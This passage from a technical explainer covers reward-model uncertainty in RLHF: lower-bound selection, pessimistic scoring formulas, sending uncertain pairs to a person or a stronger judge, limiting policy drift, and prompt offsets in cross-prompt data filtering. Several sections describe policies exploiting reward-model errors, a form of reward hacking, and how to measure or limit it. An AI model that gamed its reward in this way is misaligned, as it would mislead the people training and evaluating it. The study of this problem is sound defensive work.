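The penalty may be partly a preference for a familiar format. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the penalty moved a wordy, wrong solution from near the top of 1,000 responses to near the bottom, and a short, correct one the other way. But only the correct solution followed the instruction to put the final answer after a certain marker. On reasoning problems with a fixed answer format, familiar responses are more likely to be correct. That is much less certain for medical advice, where "cook the chicken to 47°C" would look as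 familiar as the right temperature, and an unusually good explanation might look unfamiliar.

In a new domain, every response may be novel. If all 30 answers to a prompt about ibuprofen have high novelty scores, the amount of novelty they share doesn't affect which answer is chosen, but it is a good reason to send the prompt to a person.

### Choosing by a lower bound

A system can also use uncertainty to choose more cautiously. Instead of the highest score, it picks the response with the highest lower bound:

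lower bound = margin over a reference answer − c × standard error of that margin

Take the example from the section on coverage, with 100 comparisons on warnings and 4 on length. The fitted weights are 1 per warning and 0.5 per hundred words. Suppose the company has an ordinary answer to the ibuprofen question as its reference, and two alternatives. With c = 1, the calculation is:

| Answer | Difference from the reference | Margin | Standard error | Lower bound |
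|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | Two more warnings | 2.0 | 0.44 | 1.56 |
| Long | Five hundred more words | 2.5 | 3.59 | −1.09 |

The long answer ranks first by the plain score, but using the lower bound with any c above 0.16 changes the choice to the careful answer, because almost all of the long answer's lead comes from four comparisons.

The result also depends on the reference. If the long answer were the reference, its lower bound would be 0. The careful answer would have a margin of −0.5 with a standard error of 3.6, so the system would choose the long answer. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the training data as the reference. The system then departs from a typical answer only when it has good evidence that another is better.

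They also prove that the pessimistic choice can succeed where the plain one fails. A single overrated response that appears in few comparisons can make the plain choice wrong, even if all the other scores are accurate. In the four-response case described earlier, more data doesn't fix this, but with high probability the loss of the pessimistic choice shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

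The general guarantee requires the comparisons to cover the difference between the best responses and the reference. They don't have to cover every bad response a policy might write, because the lower bound reduces the scores of responses they don't cover. If the comparisons don't cover the best responses, the method still does nearly as well as any policy whose responses they do cover. The company could miss an excellent but unusual answer while avoiding a bad one that scores well.

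The proof assumes that the true score is a weighted sum of known features, so the lower bound, like the variance it uses, does not account for residuals or changed standards.

### How much to subtract

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one formula that covers several common rules. They imagine an adversary that can lower a response's expected reward by changing the reward model's distribution of possible scores. The adversary pays a cost of β for each unit of change, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The worst it can do is

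cautious score = −β log(average of exp(−r/β))

where the average runs over the possible scores r. When β is very large, this is the ordinary average. When β is close to 0, it is the lowest score that any member gives. If the scores follow a bell curve, it equals

average − variance/(2β)

which is the rule they recommend by default. They set β to the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, although they say the two need not be equal.

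For example, suppose eight of ten members score a response at 2 and the other two score it at −2. The average is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| β | Full formula | Default rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −11.6 |

With β at 0.1, the default rule gives a score far below the most pessimistic member's, a flaw Hahami and colleagues acknowledge. A builder with a small β should use the full formula, or set the penalty strength separately and test several values.

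The variance estimate is also rough. For an ensemble of K members, its typical relative error is √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% for five members and 32% for 20. Reducing the error to 20% takes 51 members. Hahami and colleagues prefer the default rule for small ensembles because the finer details of the distribution are even harder to estimate.

Their derivation also shows that penalizing uncertainty is a choice. If the builder treats the reward model's distribution as correct and averages over it, the same mathematics adds variance/(2β) to the score, so uncertain responses get a bonus. The reason to subtract it instead is that a policy may exploit the reward model's errors. Subtracting it helps only if the variance is larger where those errors are larger, which is not the case for the lists in the Eisenstein experiment.

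### Asking a person or a stronger judge

A lower bound still makes a choice, even when every option is poorly covered. The alternative is to abstain and pass the decision on.

In the earlier example, the reward model was not confident on 460 of the 1,000 pairs. Suppose a pharmacist orders 95% of pairs correctly. If the company sends her those 460, she gets 437 right and the reward model gets 500 of the other 540 right, for a total of 94%. If it sends her 460 random pairs instead, the reward model gets only 432 of the remaining 540 right, and the total is 87%. Choosing the pairs by the model's confidence therefore adds seven percentage points without giving her more pairs to review. It does not correct the 40 pairs on which the model is confident and wrong, because those are never sent to her.

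Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, with a language model in place of the pharmacist. A fast reward model scores the pairs on which its uncertainty is low, and the rest go to an expensive judge that reasons before answering. On reward model benchmarks, this was significantly more accurate than sending the same number of pairs to the judge at random. It also improved policies trained with the combined system.

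The company can rank pairs by the chance that their order is wrong, Φ(−|margin| / standard error), and send the pharmacist as many of the top-ranked pairs as time allows. A pair with a large margin can rank above one with a small margin if its standard error is large enough. If the standard error is small and raters are split, the pharmacist's opinion adds little, and it would be better to ask the user whether they want a short answer or a careful one.

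A generative reward model could in principle report a confidence level with each judgement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that an AI judge must be able to identify when to seek further guidance, but warns that language models are unreliable at reporting their own uncertainty. The paper recommends checking a judge's confidence against the most reliable judgements available.

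The company should run that check on a topic kept out of training, because a warning that works on familiar prompts may fail on a new subject, where the company needs it. For instance, it could retrain the model without any prompts on painkillers and see whether the model's errors on painkillers fall mostly among the pairs that the warning flags.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

The company can also give the policy less room to exploit errors. For best-of-N sampling, that means using a smaller N. Eisenstein and colleagues cite an upper limit on how far this moves the distribution of responses from the original policy's, measured by KL divergence:

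log N − (N − 1)/N

This is 0.6 for N = 4, 2.4 for N = 30 and 5.2 for N = 512. In reinforcement learning, which usually moves a policy further, a stronger penalty on drift has the same effect. But the penalty applies to all changes alike, so it also limits improvements that the reward model scores correctly.

Keeping a policy close to the original model may not always make it safer. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train three versions of a 14-billion-parameter policy, with weak, medium and strong penalties for moving away from the original model. They then trained each version further against an ensemble of three small reward models and tracked its accuracy on GSM8K.

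| Penalty in the first stage | Distance from the reward models' training data | Disagreement in the ensemble | Damage from exploiting the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.175 | 1.80 | 31 |
| Medium | – | 2.03 | 43 |
| Strong | 0.163 | 2.09 | 146 |

The most conservative version's responses were closest to the average training response, yet ensemble disagreement was highest on them. A novelty detector based on that distance would have rated them the safest of the three. "Pessimism" here means staying near the original model in the first stage, so the experiment doesn't test the lower bounds that Zhu and colleagues propose.

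The evidence for the paradox is weak and comes from three settings with one family of models. The damage measure is the area where growth in reward exceeds growth in accuracy, but that gap was negative for most of training. Sahoo and colleagues blame a loss of variety in the conservative policy's responses, yet the variety they measured was almost the same in all three versions, and their derivation implies that a stronger penalty should increase it. They also measured distance before the second stage and disagreement during it. Their training procedure did nothing to fix the prompt offset, so part of the disagreement may be about the zero point rather than the answers.

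The result is still a reason to track distance and disagreement separately during training. The company could compute both on a few hundred of the policy's responses at regular intervals, and pause to collect new comparisons when either rises. It should also send the pharmacist a small random sample of responses each time and measure simple features such as length and the share that are lists. A single list would not have looked unusual in the Eisenstein experiment, since 8% of the training responses were lists, but a rise from 8% to 50% is easy to see.

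## Comparing scores between different prompts

Suppose the cooking company wants to fine-tune its assistant on the best 30% of the responses it has collected. It could score all 200,000 with its reward model and keep the top 60,000. But the model was trained only on comparisons between responses to the same question. It may rank the responses to every question correctly and still score a worse response to one question above a better response to another.

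### The constant that training cannot detect

Take a reward model r and add a number c(x) to the scores of all responses to prompt x. Each prompt can have a different number. The new margin between responses A and B is

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

which is the same as the old one. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on these margins, so it can't distinguish the two models, and neither can pairwise accuracy. The number c(x) is the prompt offset.

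For example, suppose two answers about chicken score 2 and 1, two answers about ibuprofen score 0 and −1, and the company keeps the two highest-scoring answers of the four.

| Added to the ibuprofen scores | Chicken | Ibuprofen | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 1 | 0, −1 | Both on chicken |
| 1.5 | 2, 1 | 1.5, 0.5 | The better one on each |
| 4 | 2, 1 | 4, 3 | Both on ibuprofen |

The order within each prompt never changes, and all three versions fit the comparisons equally well.

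Whether this matters depends on what the company does with the scores:

| Use | Effect of prompt offsets |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of several responses to one prompt | None |
| Comparing two policies on the same prompts | None |
| Comparing policies tested on different prompts | Can change which one looks better |
| Keeping the top-scoring share of a dataset | Changes which responses stay |
| Blocking every response below a fixed score | Changes which responses get through |
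| Routing a prompt to whichever language model should score highest on it | None |
| Routing a prompt to a stronger model if the first answer scores below a fixed threshold | Changes which prompts move |

In reinforcement learning, an offset shifts every policy's expected reward on a prompt by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. The extra variation in reward can still make training noisier.

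*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer before using scores for routing or safety checks. A common kind uses a rising curve, fitted to labelled responses, to turn each score into a probability. But using a single curve for all prompts keeps the scores in the same order. If the ibuprofen scores were 4 points too high relative to the chicken scores, the ibuprofen answers will still rank too high after calibration.

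### Two exams without a common scale

Exam boards have the same problem, because Rasch's model also uses only the difference between ability and difficulty. If two schools take different exams, adding 2 to every student's ability and every question's difficulty at one school changes none of the model's predictions. *Module 6 Linking and Equating I CTT Methods* (2025) points out that raw marks also make it hard to separate differences between tests from differences between the groups who took them.

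*Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 11* (2026) lists several ways to link two exams. The same students can take both, or the board can split students at random and assume that the two groups are equally able. Different groups can also take exams that share some questions. Suppose three shared questions have difficulties of −0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 at the first school and 0.6, 1.1 and 2.1 at the second. The second school's difficulties are higher by 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2, so the board subtracts the average, about 1.07, from every ability and difficulty at that school.

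For a reward model, raters who judge answers to many prompts on one scale can provide the link, as students who take both exams do. A simpler method, which doesn't need those ratings, is to subtract each prompt's average score. This resembles the random split. It assumes that a language model's answers are equally good on average for every prompt, so any difference in average score comes from the offset. If the language model writes well about chicken and badly about ibuprofen, the subtraction removes a real difference in quality.

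### Testing the selection directly

*Poolwise* measures how well reward models select responses across prompts. It pools responses to many prompts, scores them all, keeps the top 30% and averages their quality labels. It reports accuracy within prompts separately. The main test uses 378 prompts with four responses each from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4, so the method keeps 454 of 1,512 responses. Random selection gives an average rating of 2.83, and selecting by the ratings themselves gives 3.73. Six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 3.20 to 3.33.

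To find out whether learning each prompt's average rating helps, the researchers trained small models on ratings from 5,239 other prompts. The squared error for one prompt's responses splits into two parts:

average of (score − rating)² = variance of (score − rating) + (average score − average rating)²

The first part teaches the model how responses to one prompt differ. The second pulls the prompt's average score towards its average rating, which fixes the offset. One version of the model was trained with both parts, another with both parts but with the average ratings shuffled between prompts, and a third with only the first part. All three used the same data, starting weights and number of training steps, with five random seeds each. The table gives results on 1,123 held-out prompts, where random selection scores 2.85.

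| Average ratings in training | Rating of kept responses, 1.7B | Accuracy within prompts, 1.7B | Rating of kept responses, 0.6B | Accuracy within prompts, 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.35 | 75.3% | 3.30 | 73.4% |
| Shuffled | 3.23 | 74.7% | 3.18 | 73.7% |
| Left out | 3.23 | 76.1% | 3.20 | 74.2% |

At both sizes, the model trained without average ratings was the most accurate at comparing responses to the same prompt, but it selected worse responses than the model trained with correct averages. At the larger size, the difference was 0.12 points, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.16. Correct averages increased the improvement over random selection by about a third. Someone who chose between these two models by pairwise accuracy would therefore pick the one that is worse at filtering data.

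In a second experiment, the researchers trained on preference pairs from HelpSteer2, a later dataset. The 1.7B model with correct averages beat an ordinary Bradley–Terry model by 0.18 points. The free offset probably explains only part of that gap, because the model trained without averages also beat the Bradley–Terry model by 0.12 points.

### What subtracting the average costs

The researchers also subtracted an average score for each prompt from the scores given by finished reward models. To avoid using the candidates themselves, they computed this average from 12 reference answers per prompt, written by two small language models. The subtraction can't change any ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the quality of the selected responses for all six reward models.

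| Reward model | Share of selection replaced | Rating of responses removed | Rating of responses added | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 50% | 3.31 | 2.65 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 3.24 | 2.71 | −0.26 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 31% | 3.27 | 2.79 | −0.15 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 38% | 3.15 | 2.76 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 28% | 3.30 | 2.84 | −0.13 |
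| DPA-Mistral-7B | 23% | 3.21 | 2.92 | −0.07 |

The last column is the share replaced times the difference between the two ratings. For the first model, that is 0.5 × (2.65 − 3.31), or −0.33. After the subtraction, the models kept more responses from prompts whose answers were all poor and fewer from prompts whose answers were all good.

The loss appeared whether the researchers kept 10% of the responses or 70%. With two Claude models as judges, the losses were 0.10 and 0.22 points. On a test of precise instructions, the share of selected responses that followed the instructions fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. The losses were smaller on news summaries, and one model showed none.

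Subtracting only part of the average didn't help. The researchers chose the fraction that worked best on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. That fraction was zero for five of the six models and at most a tenth for the sixth.

### Why free offsets are still informative

Discarding the offsets does harm even though the training loss never constrained them, probably because all prompts share the same weights. Suppose the model learns a weight of 2 for answering the question, from prompts where one response did and the other didn't. It then adds 2 points to each response on a prompt where all four answer the question, and adds nothing on a prompt where all four fail to answer it. The shared weight puts the first group above the second, although nobody compared them.

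A model could add an arbitrary constant to all of a prompt's scores without changing the loss, but nothing in particular pushes a network that scores everything with the same weights to learn one. Only the weights on features that depend on the prompt alone, such as the earlier weight of 3 for medical prompts, are completely unconstrained by the loss.

Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues suggest something similar in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026). Training data usually contain many prompts with few responses each, which may push a model towards a single scale for all prompts. Refusals may also get low scores whatever the prompt, which would give different prompts something in common. They describe both ideas as speculation.

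*Poolwise* provides some evidence. A predictor that gave all four responses to a prompt the same value still selected responses rated 3.02 to 3.15, well above random selection. The correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating was between 0.40 and 0.58. It fell to between −0.03 and 0.15 when the researchers replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction. The useful information therefore depends on reading each response with its own prompt.

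The offsets also contain a lot of variation that isn't in people's ratings. Differences between prompts account for 45% to 65% of the variance in model scores on HelpSteer but only 26% of the variance in ratings. On HelpSteer2, most models gave lower scores to responses to longer prompts, although people's ratings showed no clear difference. Subtracting the average removes this distortion but also removes the useful part of the offsets, and on these data the loss outweighed the gain.

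Fixed thresholds are unreliable for the same reason. A threshold set to keep 30% of responses on one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% on the other half, but for five of the six models it kept 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2. Some of that increase may be justified, since the two datasets have different responses and raters.

### How far to rely on these results

The main test of finished reward models has only 378 prompts, and one person rated each response. The other two tests changed the subject, the source of the responses and the measure of quality together, so they can't show which of these affects the loss. The training experiments used models with at most 1.7 billion parameters.

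The researchers did not detect any benefit from training a language model on the selected data. They filtered a pool of responses with the original scores and again with the averages subtracted, then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on each set. The sets had little overlap, but both policies won only 50% to 51% of comparisons against the untrained one, and neither of two judges preferred one policy to the other. Neither policy clearly improved, so this result doesn't show that the choice of scores is unimportant. The judges also often changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places.

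### Getting scores that share a scale

The most direct remedy is to train on ratings, since squared error penalises an offset that differs from the raters' averages. But the raters must use the scale in the same way. If a strict pharmacist rates every medical answer and a generous cook rates every recipe, the model will learn the difference between the raters as a difference between the subjects. Giving each rater a random mix of prompts avoids this.

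Comparisons between answers to different prompts also constrain the offsets, if raters can make them sensibly. If every prompt had a completely free offset, linking 100,000 prompts would take at least 99,999 such comparisons. Shared features should greatly reduce that number.

Users' reactions are a cheaper source of labels. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify users' replies to chatbot responses, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction. After dropping the unclear cases, they had 186,000 responses labelled on a four-level scale. Their reward model predicts the chance that a response exceeds each of the first three levels and adds these chances to 1. If the chances are 90%, 70% and 20%, the score is 2.8.

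On 948 responses to different prompts, the model separated satisfied from dissatisfied users better than reward models trained on comparisons did. This test favours the model because the labels came from much the same procedure as its training data. In the *Poolwise* test, the 8-billion-parameter version selected responses rated 3.24, no better than ordinary reward models. Users' reactions can also be a poor guide to quality. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 cases in which users complained about a justified refusal. Without those corrections, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy at preferring proper refusals fell from 90% to 29%.

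Hasanaliyev and colleagues predict a prompt's average reward before anyone generates a response. For each of 4,000 prompts, they had five language models write 32 responses each and averaged the scores. They then fitted a linear model to half of the prompts, with only each prompt's embedding as input. On the other half, it explained 22% to 59% of the variance in average reward, depending on the language model and the reward model. Within a single category of prompts it often did worse, and for some combinations it was less accurate than guessing the category's average.

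The average score can be predictable without measuring quality. If a reward model added 3 points to every response to a medical prompt for no reason, a linear model could predict the added points perfectly. The method works for routing because it compares the predictions for several language models on the same prompt, so the offset cancels. For all three reward models tested, routing this way gave a better trade-off between quality and cost than sending every prompt to one language model.

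For its own filtering, the cooking company could have people rate about 1,500 responses from several hundred prompts and check which scores select the best ones. The comparison should include the rule of keeping the best response to each prompt, which avoids offsets between prompts but keeps a response even when all four are bad. A test of that size can detect differences of roughly 0.1 points.

### When subtracting an offset makes sense

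In *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) subtract offsets for a different purpose, which is to stop a policy from writing in one format whatever the user asks for. Suppose every response to a request for an advert is an advert, and every response to a request for a technical article is an article. The comparisons then contain no evidence about which format suits which request. If the reward model happens to score articles higher, this arbitrary difference between prompts causes errors within a single prompt, because a policy can raise its reward by answering a request for an advert with an article.

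In one of their examples, a user asked for an advert, but an ordinary reward model scored an article slightly higher (−3.01) than an advert (−3.15). Their method adds a second output that predicts, from the prompt alone, the average score of its responses. During training, a penalty keeps both responses' scores close to that prediction, and the method subtracts the prediction from the score before reinforcement learning. With this method, the advert scored −4.19 and the article −5.76.

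The subtraction can't have caused that reversal, because it changes both scores by the same amount. The reversal must come from the training penalty, which also shrinks the margin between the two responses. This may be why accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons fell from 90% to 74%, although it rose by about 3 points on safety and reasoning. Policies trained with the method improved on two of four standard benchmarks, stayed level on one and did slightly worse on the other. A version that also corrected for length did better, raising the score on a conversation test from 3.09 to 3.67.

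These results don't conflict with the losses in *Poolwise*, because reinforcement learning needs only the differences between responses to one prompt, while filtering a dataset also needs the differences between prompts. A company that uses one reward model for both should keep the original scores for filtering, even if it subtracts a prompt average during reinforcement learning.
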